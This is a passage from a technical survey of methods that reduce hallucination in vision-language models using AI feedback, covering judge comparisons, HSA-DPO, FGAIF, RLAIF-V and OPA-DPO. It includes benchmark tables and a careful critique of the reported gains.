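The obvious way to avoid GPT-4V was to have an open model do the same job. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* in February 2024. They took 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, collected about 17,000 answers from six models, and compared the verdicts of several judges with those of six human annotators, all co-authors of the paper. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose the better of two, and ranked batches.

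| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, ties allowed | Agreement on pairs, no ties | Ranking distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 0.509 | 0.615 | 0.432 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 0.438 | 0.644 | 0.486 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 0.184 | 0.460 | 0.648 | 0.501 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.225 | 0.384 | 0.504 | 0.597 |

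The ranking distance is the number of edits needed to turn the judge's ranking into the human one, divided by the number of answers. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses these three tasks to test judges.

LLaVA-1.5 13B did about as well as random guessing when choosing between two answers. Its scores were not much better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fact that it, like Gemini, tended to give almost everything about 4 out of 5. Such scores are of little use for Silkie's method, because most pairs would be ties.

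The comparison is somewhat unfair to the open models because GPT-4V and Gemini wrote an analysis before giving a verdict. The LLaVA models couldn't do this reliably, so Chen and colleagues asked them for the verdict alone. The tasks also include mathematics, charts and web pages, where a judge can fail for reasons unrelated to hallucination. But the gap was much the same on COCO photographs alone, with a correlation of 0.247 for LLaVA-1.5 13B and 0.454 for GPT-4V. One open model, LLaVA-1.6 34B, did beat the closed model Gemini at choosing between two answers without ties.

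LLaVA-1.5 had done better at judging single claims in the FaithScore experiments, but it only slightly outperformed always answering "yes". By early 2024, there was good evidence that open models judged whole answers poorly, but only modest evidence that they judged single claims well.

### The case for a stronger teacher and the case against

GPT-4V was the best automatic judge available, and it could label far more data than people could. When Li and colleagues trained on its labels in VLFeedback, they saw almost no improvement with less than a fifth of the dataset and steady improvement above that. A fifth is about 16,000 instructions, more than either human-labeled collection contained.

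Cost is the weakest of the objections. Li and colleagues put GPT-4V's price at $0.004 per instruction, or about $330 for the whole dataset. They call this 1/45 of the human cost, though their table lists a human price of $0.50 per instruction, which implies 1/125. Xiao and colleagues estimate that labelling 16,000 examples would cost $1,600 with GPT-4V, or $0.10 each, and $4,800 with people. Their GPT-4V price may be 25 times higher than Li's because their labels cover every sentence and take longer to write. A university group could afford either GPT-4V total, though it would have to pay again for each new model.

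Closed access is a more serious problem. Researchers can't inspect a hosted model to find out why it made a mistake, and once its owner retires it, nobody can extend the dataset with the same annotator.

GPT-4V's own hallucinations matter most for this subject. Xiao and colleagues had people label segments of answers as hallucinated or not, then tested GPT-4V on them with two worked examples in the prompt. It found 98.7% of the hallucinated segments, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were hallucinated. Its accuracy was 63.3%. The published figures imply that about 54% of the segments contained a hallucination, so flagging every segment would have given about 54% accuracy. LLaVA-1.6 34B came close to flagging every segment, and its accuracy was 56.7%.

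Yu and colleagues' objection that there may be no stronger model to learn from applies fully to imitating a teacher's answers. It applies less to learning from a judge's feedback, because checking an answer can be easier than writing one, and a judge may have information that the writer lacks. Xiao and colleagues used a judge that had such information.

### HSA-DPO: a detector trained on GPT-4's labels

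In hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), Xiao and colleagues used proprietary models to label a limited set of answers, then trained an open model to take over the labeling.

First, the model to be improved writes detailed descriptions and answers to reasoning questions. GPT-4V checks the answers against the image. GPT-4 checks the descriptions using only text, namely the objects, attributes and positions that people recorded for each image in the public dataset Visual Genome. For each sentence with a hallucination, the output gives the type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason, a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major), and a reason for the severity.

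Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open vision-language model, to produce the same output from the image and the answer. This detector checks new answers without any proprietary model. LLaVA-1.5 13B rewrites each faulty answer using the detector's findings. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one, much as in RLHF-V but without human annotators.

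On the human-labelled segments where GPT-4V reached 63.3%, the detector reached 87.3%. It could outdo GPT-4V, its teacher, because many of its training labels drew on human records of the image, which GPT-4V didn't have during the test. The detector had also learned the labelling scheme that Xiao and colleagues used to build the test. Its lead was smaller on MHaluBench, a benchmark from another group. There it scored a macro-F1 of 85.5 for single claims, against 79.1 for GPT-4V alone and 81.6 for GPT-4V with vision tools.

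The training loss adds severity to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)} - S_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the rewrite, $\hat{y}_i$ is the original answer, and $S_i$ is the original's average severity over all its sentences, where a correct sentence counts as 0. With $S_i = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. A larger $S_i$ makes the initial push against the original answer stronger, so severe cases get more weight than mild ones. But the push can still be weaker than in ordinary DPO, even when the answer contains a severe error. An answer with one major error in six sentences has $S_i = 3/6 = 0.5$, which halves the push at the start of training.

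LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less on object measures. Its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 46.3% to 5.3%, and the share of its AMBER answers with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 13.4%. These relative reductions of 89% and 63% are larger than the 76.3% and 36.1% in the paper's abstract, and the paper's figures don't explain the mismatch. AMBER coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 47.3%, and the MMHal-Bench score rose only from 2.42 to 2.61.

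Most of the reduction in hallucination came from finding the specific errors, and severity contributed little. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs already reached 6.7% on Object HalBench. The rate was 42.1% when LLaVA rewrote answers without the detector's list of errors. It was 17.0% when coarse feedback from GPT-4V replaced the sentence-level labels, though coverage stayed higher at 53.6%.

### Reusing the severity labels in 2026

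Xiao and colleagues released their annotations, and *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) used newer proprietary models to check 8,386 of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini each judged whether the rewrite was a real improvement. A pair passed if either model approved it, and 568 pairs failed. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised that number to 1,254, so the apparent quality of the data depends heavily on the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 7B then repaired rejected rewrites, and GPT-4.1 mini selected which repairs to keep.

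For the checked pairs, Alqahtani and colleagues used severity differently. They average it over the flagged errors, divide by 3 to get $\bar{S}_i$, and require a larger gap between the two answers when the errors are worse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\mathbb{E}_i \log \sigma\left(\beta\,[\Delta_i - \lambda \bar{S}_i]\right)$$

$\Delta_i$ is the gap from ordinary DPO, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Even the most severe errors add only 0.5 to the required gap, which was 10 in the worked example earlier. At the start of training, that strengthens the update by about 2.5%, so the severity term can hardly have affected the results.

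| Training of LLaVA-1.5 7B | Object HalBench, answers (%) | AMBER, answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, unchecked pairs | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| HSA-DPO, unchecked pairs | 38.0 | 25.1 | 50.0 |
| Margin, checked pairs | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 |
| Margin, checked with two examples | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 |

The differences between the four trained models are small, and Alqahtani and colleagues ran each set-up only once. In the original work, Xiao and colleagues reported that 8,000 pairs were enough to bring LLaVA-1.5 below GPT-4V's 13.6% on Object HalBench, but Alqahtani and colleagues reached only 38.0% with a similar number of pairs and the same kind of loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the data and warn that their scores may not match published protocols. This isn't a strict replication,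 but the gap suggests that the gains depend on more than the released labels.

### FGAIF: an open model checks the claims

*FGAIF* (fine-grained AI feedback; Jing and Du, 2024) does not use proprietary models as judges. It turns FaithScore, a metric from earlier work also led by Jing, into training data.

LLaVA 7B describes COCO photographs, and a program divides each description into sub-sentences. As in FaithScore, ChatGPT extracts the claims and LLaVA-1.5 checks each one against the image. ChatGPT also receives the surrounding text so it can replace pronouns. If any claim of a given type (object, attribute or relation) fails the check, the sub-sentence counts as hallucinated for that type.

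Jing and Du used these labels from 3,500 examples to train three reward models, one for each type of error. They then trained LLaVA with PPO, giving a reward at the end of every sub-sentence instead of one for the whole answer. Although LLaVA-1.5 also hallucinates, Jing and Du argue that a short verdict on a single claim leaves much less room for hallucination than a long description does.

The best evidence comes from MMHal-Bench, where claim-by-claim feedback cut the hallucination rate from 67% to 36%, a difference far too large for chance even with 96 questions. LLaVA-RLHF, a model of the same size trained on human preferences, had a rate of 68%. When Jing and Du replaced the three reward models with a single one that scored whole answers, the rate was 60%, so most of the gain came from the detail in the feedback.

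Other results are weaker than they first appear. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 22.0% for the original LLaVA to 6.2% for FGAIF, but it was already 7.0% for the version without claim feedback. FGAIF's captions were also less than a third as long as the original LLaVA's. FaithScore rose from 89.1% to 91.2%, but it splits and checks answers in nearly the same way as the process that produced the training labels, so the increase isn't independent confirmation.

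FGAIF still needed ChatGPT to split the text and a separate stage to train the reward models. But an open model judged the text against the image, and neither people nor GPT-4V labelled any of its answers.

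## How RLAIF-V turns claim checks into preference pairs (2024)

RLAIF-V followed FGAIF in May 2024 and needs neither ChatGPT nor separate reward models. An open language model splits the answers into claims, and DPO trains the vision-language model directly on pairs ranked by the claim checks.

Yu and colleagues ran this pipeline in two setups. In the first, LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote the answers and LLaVA-NeXT, a newer open model with 34 billion parameters, was the verifier. In the second, OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, did both jobs.

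### Sampling answers under the same conditions

A language model generates text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. If each token is drawn at random according to those probabilities, the same model can produce different answers to the same question. RLAIF-V samples $n$ answers to each instruction from the policy model in this way, changing only the random seed and keeping the image, prompt and sampling settings fixed.

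RLAIF-V pairs answers generated by one model under the same conditions, which Yu and colleagues call the deconfounded strategy. Silkie's pairs came from different models. Two answers from the same model tend to share a style, so more of the difference between them is in content.

The instructions come from seven public datasets, which include everyday photographs, film images, landmarks and pictures containing text. Some instructions ask for a long description and others for a short answer. Each round of training uses 4,000 instructions.

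### From an answer to yes/no questions

Yu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to generate 2,000 examples of splitting answers into claims and writing questions about those claims. They then fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3 8B on these examples. On eight GPUs, collecting the examples took 1.2 hours and fine-tuning took half an hour. The fine-tuned model then did both tasks for all the answers.

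The splitting prompt contains the original instruction as well as the answer. The output should be facts written as self-contained sentences, without opinions. Including the instruction matters for short answers. If the question is "What colour is the bus?" and the answer is "Red", the answer can't be checked alone, but with the question it becomes "The bus is red." However, a false assumption in the question can end up among the answer's claims. If the question is about the colour of a cat that isn't in the image, the splitter may list the cat's presence as a fact.

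The same small model then turns each claim into a question. In one of the paper's examples, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The prompt forbids changing the tense or adding content, and it requires the question to keep any negative word. "There is no cat under the table" should therefore become "Is there no cat under the table?" This avoids reversing the claim's meaning, but a "no" answer is still ambiguous. In English, it can mean either that there is no cat or that the claim is wrong.

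### From questions to a score

The verifier receives the image and one question at a time. It doesn't write an explanation. The program reads two numbers from it: $p_{\text{yes}}$, the probability of answering "Yes" or "yes", and $p_{\text{no}}$, the probability of "No" or "no". If $p_{\text{no}}$ is larger, the claim counts as rejected. An answer's score is the number of rejected claims with a minus sign in front:

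$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}(y), \qquad n_{\text{rej}}(y) = \text{number of claims in } y \text{ with } p_{\text{no}} > p_{\text{yes}}$$

An answer with no rejected claims scores 0, the maximum. The verifier's confidence only determines whether a claim is rejected, so a claim rejected by 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the score as much as one rejected by 0.99 to 0.01.

Any two answers to the same instruction can form a preference pair if their scores differ, and the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per instruction, chosen at random, and found that this reduced performance only slightly. A round therefore yields at most 8,000 pairs. They also filter the pairs so that preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average.

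Most of the computing goes into making the data. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, collecting the data over four rounds took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took six hours. If each instruction had ten answers with ten claims each, a single round would require 400,000 verdicts.

### A worked example

The photograph from the earlier example shows a brown dog asleep under a wooden table, with two cushionless chairs beside it. The policy model receives the photograph and the prompt "Describe the image" and writes two answers.

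- Answer A: "A brown dog is asleep under a wooden table. Two chairs stand beside the table."
- Answer B: "A brown dog is asleep under a wooden table. Three chairs stand beside the table, and one has a red cushion."

The probabilities below are invented. They leave a little room for words other than "yes" and "no".

| Claim | In answer | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
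| The dog is brown. | A and B | 0.96 | 0.03 | accepted | yes |
| The dog is asleep under the table. | A and B | 0.88 | 0.10 | accepted | yes |
| The table is wooden. | A and B | 0.41 | 0.55 | rejected | no |
| There are two chairs beside the table. | A | 0.74 | 0.23 | accepted | yes |
| There are three chairs beside the table. | B | 0.52 | 0.45 | accepted | no |
| One chair has a red cushion. | B | 0.12 | 0.85 | rejected | yes |

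Answer A has one rejected claim and scores −1, while Answer B has two and scores −2. A becomes the preferred answer, which is correct even though the verifier made two mistakes. Its mistake about the table did not affect the ranking because the claim appears in both answers and adds one to each count. Answers from the same model tend to share many claims, so same-condition sampling probably cancels many of the verifier's errors. A false assumption in the question also cancels if it appears as a claim in every answer.

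The mistake about the chairs was riskier. If the verifier had also accepted the cushion, the two answers would have tied and produced no preference pair.

### Counting against proportions

FActScore and FaithScore both score an answer by the share of its claims that are correct. RLAIF-V instead counts the rejected claims, which sometimes gives a different ranking. If one answer has 2 rejected claims out of 10 and another has 1 out of 4, the shorter answer ranks higher by count, but the longer one ranks higher by proportion because only 20% of its claims were rejected, compared with 25%.

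Yu and colleagues trained a model with each rule. Human agreement in the table below is the share of pairs in which people found the preferred answer at least as good as the other.

| Scoring rule | Human agreement (%) | Object HalBench, answers (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | MHumanEval, answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of rejected claims | 96.7 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 41.8 |
| Proportion of rejected claims | 83.3 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 53.4 |

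The difference on Object HalBench is too large to be chance in the answers tested, though each result comes from a single training run. The agreement figures are less reliable. They equal 29 and 25 out of 30, so the sample may have been as small as 30 pairs, and a difference of four pairs could easily be chance. In the 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues reported the same hallucination rates with a "pairwise accuracy" of 70.0% for counts and 58.0% for proportions. Those numbers may be so much lower because ties didn't count as correct. Either way, 96.7% shouldn't be read as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is clearly better.

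Proportions have two weaknesses that probably contribute to the result. First, an answer can lower its proportion of rejected claims by adding safe statements. Adding "The sky is blue" and "The grass is green" turns 2 rejected claims out of 10 into 2 out of 12 without correcting anything. Second, proportions create preference pairs from answers with the same number of rejected claims. If two answers have one each, an answer with nine claims beats an answer with eight, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the longer answer. Counting rejected claims gives a tie, so the pair is discarded.

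The preprint also tests a third rule, which scores an answer by the average probability of "yes" over its claims. This rule did nearly as well as counting on Object HalBench, at 15.3%, but worse on MHumanEval, at 50.0%. It did best on AMBER's yes/no questions, with 81.9% accuracy against 79.9% for counting. The printed formula sums the probabilities instead of averaging them, which would favor long answers, and it is unclear which version the experiment used.

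### Why counting favours short answers

Each additional claim could be rejected because of a mistake by either the model or the verifier. Suppose the verifier rejects every claim with probability 0.2, independently of the others, so that long and short answers are equally accurate per claim. An answer with four claims then has fewer rejections than an answer with ten in 67% of comparisons, the same number in 21%, and more in 12%. If answers were compared by the proportion of claims rejected, the shorter one would be preferred 50% of the time and the longer one 45%.

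Without a correction, DPO would therefore train the model to give shorter answers as well as more accurate ones. The length filter removes the most direct incentive to write less by making preferred and rejected answers equal in word count on average.

The filter acts on the average length difference, so the two answers in a single pair can still differ a lot in length. A pair whose preferred answer is 30 words shorter offsets one whose preferred answer is 30 words longer. If the shorter preferred answers come mostly from requests for descriptions and the longer ones mostly from questions, the model could still learn to describe less.

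Word count is also a poor substitute for the number of claims. "The room has a warm and welcoming feel that invites the viewer in" is longer than "A red lamp stands on the desk", but the splitter should discard it as an opinion. An answer that replaces facts with descriptions of atmosphere stays the same length but has fewer claims that could be rejected. The score also doesn't reward true details, so two answers without rejected claims don't form a preference pair, even if one mentions three objects and the other mentions nine.

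The loss of content seems to have been small. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, tested the trained 7B model on AMBER. Hallucinations appeared in 16.2% of its descriptions, compared with 34.7% for the original LLaVA 1.5, while coverage of the objects present fell only from 51.6% to 50.4%. Because coverage counts only objects, the descriptions could still have included fewer colours, positions and other details.

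### Testing the sampling rule

To test same-condition sampling, Yu and colleagues used the instructions from RLHF-V, a dataset in which annotators corrected errors in models' answers. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three versions of the data. The table also includes the model before training.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench, answers (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) |
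|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 53.6 | 25.2 | 73.5 |
| Corrected by people | the same text before correction | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
| Corrected by people | sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 |
| Sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | sampled from LLaVA 1.5 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. The hallucination rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7% when a human-corrected text replaced the preferred sample, even though the correction should make the preferred answer more accurate. On AMBER, accuracy was no better than without training.

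Yu and colleagues hypothesize that the texts from human annotators bring "non-robust shallow patterns" into the data. The model would then learn to recognize these texts by their wording and make that wording more likely, whether or not the facts are right. Yu and colleagues didn't test this directly, for example by checking how well a program can tell preferred from rejected answers without the image.

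Another possible explanation, given in the supplement, is that none of the answers in the original RLHF-V pairs came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. About two thirds came from Muffin and LLaVA 1.0, and Yu and colleagues argue that these models make different kinds of mistakes from LLaVA 1.5. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA 1.5's scores on the eight question types have a correlation of about −0.1 with the scores of either model. This is weak evidence, because a correlation based on eight numbers is very imprecise. The explanation also fits the table poorly, since the hallucination rate was still 25.7% when LLaVA 1.5 learned from its own mistakes, with its own samples as the rejected answers.

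Another experiment supports the idea that the two answers in a pair should match in style. Yu and colleagues used pairs that OmniLMM had written and checked to train four other models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. Both answers in each pair shared a style, so the experiment shows that matched pairs can work even when another model wrote them, though not that they work as well as the model's own.

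### Errors that every sample shares

With same-condition sampling, the model can only learn to prefer something it has already written. If all $n$ answers from LLaVA 1.5 mention three chairs in a photograph that shows two, no pair will favour two chairs. Even if the verifier rejects the false claim each time, this adds one to every answer's count and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

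DPO doesn't correct the error either. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so if two answers open with the same sentence, that sentence contributes equally to both and cancels in the comparison. An identical error in a later sentence doesn't cancel exactly, because the preceding text differs, but the training signal against it is weak.

Yang and colleagues make this objection to RLAIF-V. They think it explains why the method needs a lot of data and several rounds of training. They still rate RLAIF-V above methods that insert artificial errors into correct answers or train on an expert's rewrites.

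The objection matters more when the errors are more consistent. If the model makes a mistake in 90% of its samples, the chance that at least one of ten answers avoids it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. For a mistake in 99% of samples, the chance is under 10%. Sampling therefore exposes errors where the model's output is somewhat uncertain and mostly misses those where it is nearly certain. Not every error needs its own pair, because the model can learn from other images to state counts more cautiously or to leave out objects it can barely detect. Training on other images is less likely to teach it to read a clock that it has never read correctly.

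### Why an expert's corrections may not be enough

RLHF-V had people write the missing correction, and HSA-DPO used a detector and a rewriting model. Yang and colleagues argue that plain DPO has trouble learning from such texts. The corrected answers are often what they call "off-policy", meaning that the model at the start of training would almost never write them. They call data "on-policy" if that model would write it with reasonable probability.

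Their argument begins with the objective from which DPO derives, in which $r$ is the reward for an answer:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy model has moved from the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer a probability near zero and the policy model gives it a substantial one, the fraction becomes very large, which makes the penalty large too. If the reference probability is zero, the penalty is infinite, so no finite reward can offset it.

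The same problem appears in the training steps. The strength of each DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the preferred answer's log-probability has grown than the rejected one's. At the start, $\Delta$ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Suppose training raises a corrected answer's log-probability from −150 to −100, while the rejected answer's does not change. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is now $\sigma(-5)$, or about 0.007. Updates from this pair are about 1/75 as strong as they were at the start, but the model will still practically never write the corrected answer.

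The strict version of this argument overstates the problem, because a language model gives every text some probability above zero, and a correction that changes a few words is mostly the model's own text. DPO can also reduce hallucination by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the model never learns the correction. HSA-DPO reduced hallucination with rewritten answers, although a later attempt with the released data produced a much smaller reduction.

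Yang and colleagues have direct evidence for a weaker version of the claim. They measured the probability of 200 heavily revised answers before and after training. Ordinary DPO barely changed the average log-probability per token.

### OPA-DPO: making the corrections probable first

Their solution, On-Policy Alignment (OPA) DPO, adds a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before DPO. It has four steps:

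1. LLaVA 1.5 writes an answer to each instruction by sampling.
2. GPT-4V compares the answer with the image and with an approximately correct answer. It scores each sentence for hallucination, says whether an error comes from misreading the image or from misunderstanding the language, and changes as little as possible to correct it.
3. LLaVA 1.5 trains on the revised answers and the approximately correct ones by imitation, so that both become probable.
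4. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference. The revised and the approximately correct answers are preferred, and LLaVA's original answer is rejected.

The loss has two more terms. One trains the model to favor an answer more when it sees the whole image than when 30% of the image is masked, which discourages it from ignoring the image. The other keeps preferred answers from becoming less probable during training, as they can under plain DPO.

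GPT-4V can add details that are missing from every sampled response. In one example, LLaVA describes a man playing a video game in a living room but leaves out the Christmas tree behind him. GPT-4V adds a sentence about the tree and the other decorations. Yang and colleagues also mark hallucinations in GPT-4V's feedback on that picture.

The table gives their results for LLaVA 1.5 7B. They tested RLAIF-V themselves and found a hallucination rate of 16.0% on Object HalBench, nearly twice the 8.5% in Yu and colleagues' preprint, so the table's figures are best compared only with each other.

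| Training | Object HalBench, answers (%) | AMBER, answers with a hallucination (%) | AMBER coverage (%) | MMHal-Bench, answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 | 61 |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 samples | 16.0 | 16.2 | 50.4 | 38 |
| DPO without the fine-tuning step, 4,800 samples | 23.0 | 22.6 | 48.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning step alone, 4,800 samples | 28.0 | 23.2 | 52.8 | 52 |
| OPA-DPO, 4,800 samples | 13.0 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 45 |

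OPA-DPO hallucinated less than RLAIF-V on AMBER, and with about 1,000 descriptions the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It also mentioned fewer of the objects present, so part of the improvement may come from saying less. Yang and colleagues describe the model as slightly conservative. OPA-DPO's three-point lead on Object HalBench and RLAIF-V's seven-point lead on MMHal-Bench could both be due to chance. The abstract's "additional reduction" of 13.26% on AMBER is the 4.6-point difference from RLAIF-V divided by the untrained model's 34.7%.

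Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved DPO's hallucination rate on both AMBER and Object HalBench, at the same coverage. Imitating accurate answers also reduces hallucination by itself, so this doesn't prove that the benefit came from making the corrections probable. Fine-tuning alone left 67% of the original AMBER rate, and DPO alone left 65%. If the two effects multiplied, the combination would reach 15.1%. It reached 11.6%, which suggests that fine-tuning does make DPO more effective. On Object HalBench, the combination reached 13.0%, slightly worse than the 11.6% predicted by the same calculation. For the 13B model, it did better than predicted on both benchmarks. Together, these results moderately support the on-policy argument.

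The original objection to RLAIF-V concerned errors that appear in every sample, and none of these tests isolates them. Coverage, the share of objects present that the model mentions, does give a hint about missing details. It rose slightly after fine-tuning on the expert's answers, from 51.6% to 52.8%, then fell to 47.9% after DPO, which also reduced hallucinations.

The smaller dataset also understates the resources OPA-DPO requires. Its 4,800 samples came from RLAIF-V's data, and the approximately correct answers were RLAIF-V's preferred answers. OPA-DPO thus builds on the open pipeline and adds GPT-4V, the closed model that RLAIF-V was designed to avoid.

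## Repeated training rounds, self-labelling and the reported gains

RLAIF-V trains a model on preference pairs made from its own responses. As training changes the model, these pairs become less like what it would currently write, so Yu and colleagues pause training several times to make new ones.

### How preference pairs go stale

Suppose LLaVA 1.5 mentions a red cushion in four out of ten descriptions of the dog photograph, although neither chair has one. Many of the first preference pairs will have the cushion in the rejected answer, so DPO will train the model to mention it less often. Once the model mentions it in only one out of a hundred descriptions, those pairs will produce weak updates.

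Meanwhile, the model may also have started to describe a tablecloth that isn't there. No answer in the old data mentions a tablecloth, so the old pairs don't directly discourage it. Yu and colleagues use the term distribution shift for this problem, in which the data stay fixed while the model's output moves away from them.

New samples contain the model's current errors. Images that the model already describes without a rejected claim drop out automatically. Sampling again may also expose some errors that all the earlier samples shared, if training on other images has made those errors slightly less frequent.

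In later rounds, the verifier's mistakes also make up a growing share of its rejections. If a verifier rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, an answer with three false claims and seven true ones receives an average of 2.1 correct rejections and 0.7 mistaken ones. Once training has reduced the false claims to one in ten, the averages are 0.7 and 0.9, so most rejections are mistakes. Some of these mistakes cancel out when two answers share a claim, but the verifier's accuracy still limits what additional rounds can achieve.

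### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each of 4,000 instructions.
2. The splitting model and the verifier score the answers, which yields at most 8,000 pairs.
3. DPO goes through the pairs four times in batches of eight, making at most 4,000 updates.
4. The resulting model starts the next round with a new set of instructions.

Yu and colleagues ran four rounds, totalling 16,000 instructions and at most 16,000 updates. The verifier stays the same throughout. When OmniLMM labels itself, the original model remains the verifier and only a copy is trained, so training can't raise the copy's score by making the verifier more lenient.

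If Yu and colleagues used each round's starting model as the reference, as is usual in DPO, $\beta$ only limits how far the model moves within each round. Over four rounds, the model can then move further from the original than it could in a single run, which helps it unlearn errors but also raises the risk that it loses other abilities.

The 12B model took about as long as the 7B model, with 50 hours of data collection and 8 hours of training on the same hardware. Each round therefore takes about half a day of sampling and checking, and two hours or less of training. Making new pairs after every update would match the data to the model more closely, but Yu and colleagues think it would take too much computation and make training unstable.

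The test of repeated rounds used the 12B model, whose smaller verifier reduced the compute needed. When all the pairs came from the original model, results soon levelled off as more data was added. With new pairs in every round, object hallucination kept falling and the overall win rate on RefoMB kept rising. This is one comparison on one model, and both measures are automatic.

SENTINEL, a rival method by Peng and colleagues that uses object detectors as verifiers, reached a low hallucination rate without repeated rounds. It brought LLaVA 1.5 7B down to 4.3% on Object HalBench with a single pass over 8,600 pairs. However, it targets the kind of error this benchmark counts, while RLAIF-V covers all kinds of claims.

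### The main results

The table below gives the results for both setups, along with those for the 34B verifier and GPT-4V. The first two columns show the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination (lower is better), and the last two show win rates against GPT-4V on the 99 instructions in RefoMB's development set (higher is better).

| Model | Object HalBench (%) | MHumanEval (%) | RefoMB, fewer hallucinations (%) | RefoMB, better overall (%) |
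|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 36.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B after RLAIF-V, checked by LLaVA-NeXT | 10.5 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 22.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 18.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B after RLAIF-V, checked by itself | 4.5 | 35.6 | 58.1 | 28.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6 | – | 44.4 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Object hallucination fell by 81% in LLaVA 1.5 and by 77% in OmniLMM. On MHumanEval, where people looked for every kind of hallucination, the reductions were 34% and 32%. Both reductions are too large to be due to chance, but more than a third of the answers from the better model still contained a hallucination.

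Both figures are based on the share of answers that contain a hallucination, so the larger reduction on Object HalBench suggests that RLAIF-V is better at removing invented everyday objects than wrong counts, positions or readings of text.

The reported hallucination rates were lower in the 2024 preprint than in the later version. In the preprint, the trained 7B model had rates of 8.5% on Object HalBench and 37.7% on MHumanEval, and the 12B model had 3.3% and 29.5%. The later rates on MHumanEval are equivalent to ten more hallucinated answers out of 146 for the 7B model and nine more for the 12B model. The rate for untrained OmniLMM on Object HalBench also rose between the versions, from 12.2% to 19.4%. Yu and colleagues used a version of OmniLMM without preference training as the verifier, so the two baselines may be different versions of the model.

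In the preprint, Silkie, which learned from GPT-4V's ratings, hallucinated in 54.1% of its MHumanEval answers, compared with 61.0% for Qwen-VL-Chat, the model it started from. That is a drop of 7 points, while LLaVA 1.5 with open feedback dropped 27 points in the preprint and 23 in the later version. The two methods differ in almost every respect, including the starting model, the sampling and the number of rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. But it does show that open labels were good enough to produce a larger gain than an earlier project had achieved with GPT-4V.

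### How a student can beat its verifier

After training, LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated in 10.5% of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 12.6% for its verifier, a model five times its size. The benchmark has about 300 descriptions, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The preprint reports a larger gap on MHumanEval, 37.7% for the trained model and 53.4% for the verifier, which is stronger evidence that the smaller model hallucinates less.

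The verifier's 12.6% measures how well it writes descriptions, but RLAIF-V only uses it to answer yes/no questions. The verifier also doesn't have to answer them very accurately. Suppose answers A and B differ in one claim, which is true in A and false in B. The verifier from the earlier example rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and its mistakes are independent.

- It rejects only B's claim with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the pair is correct.
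- It rejects only A's claim with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the pair is wrong.
- In the remaining 34% of cases the answers tie and there is no pair.

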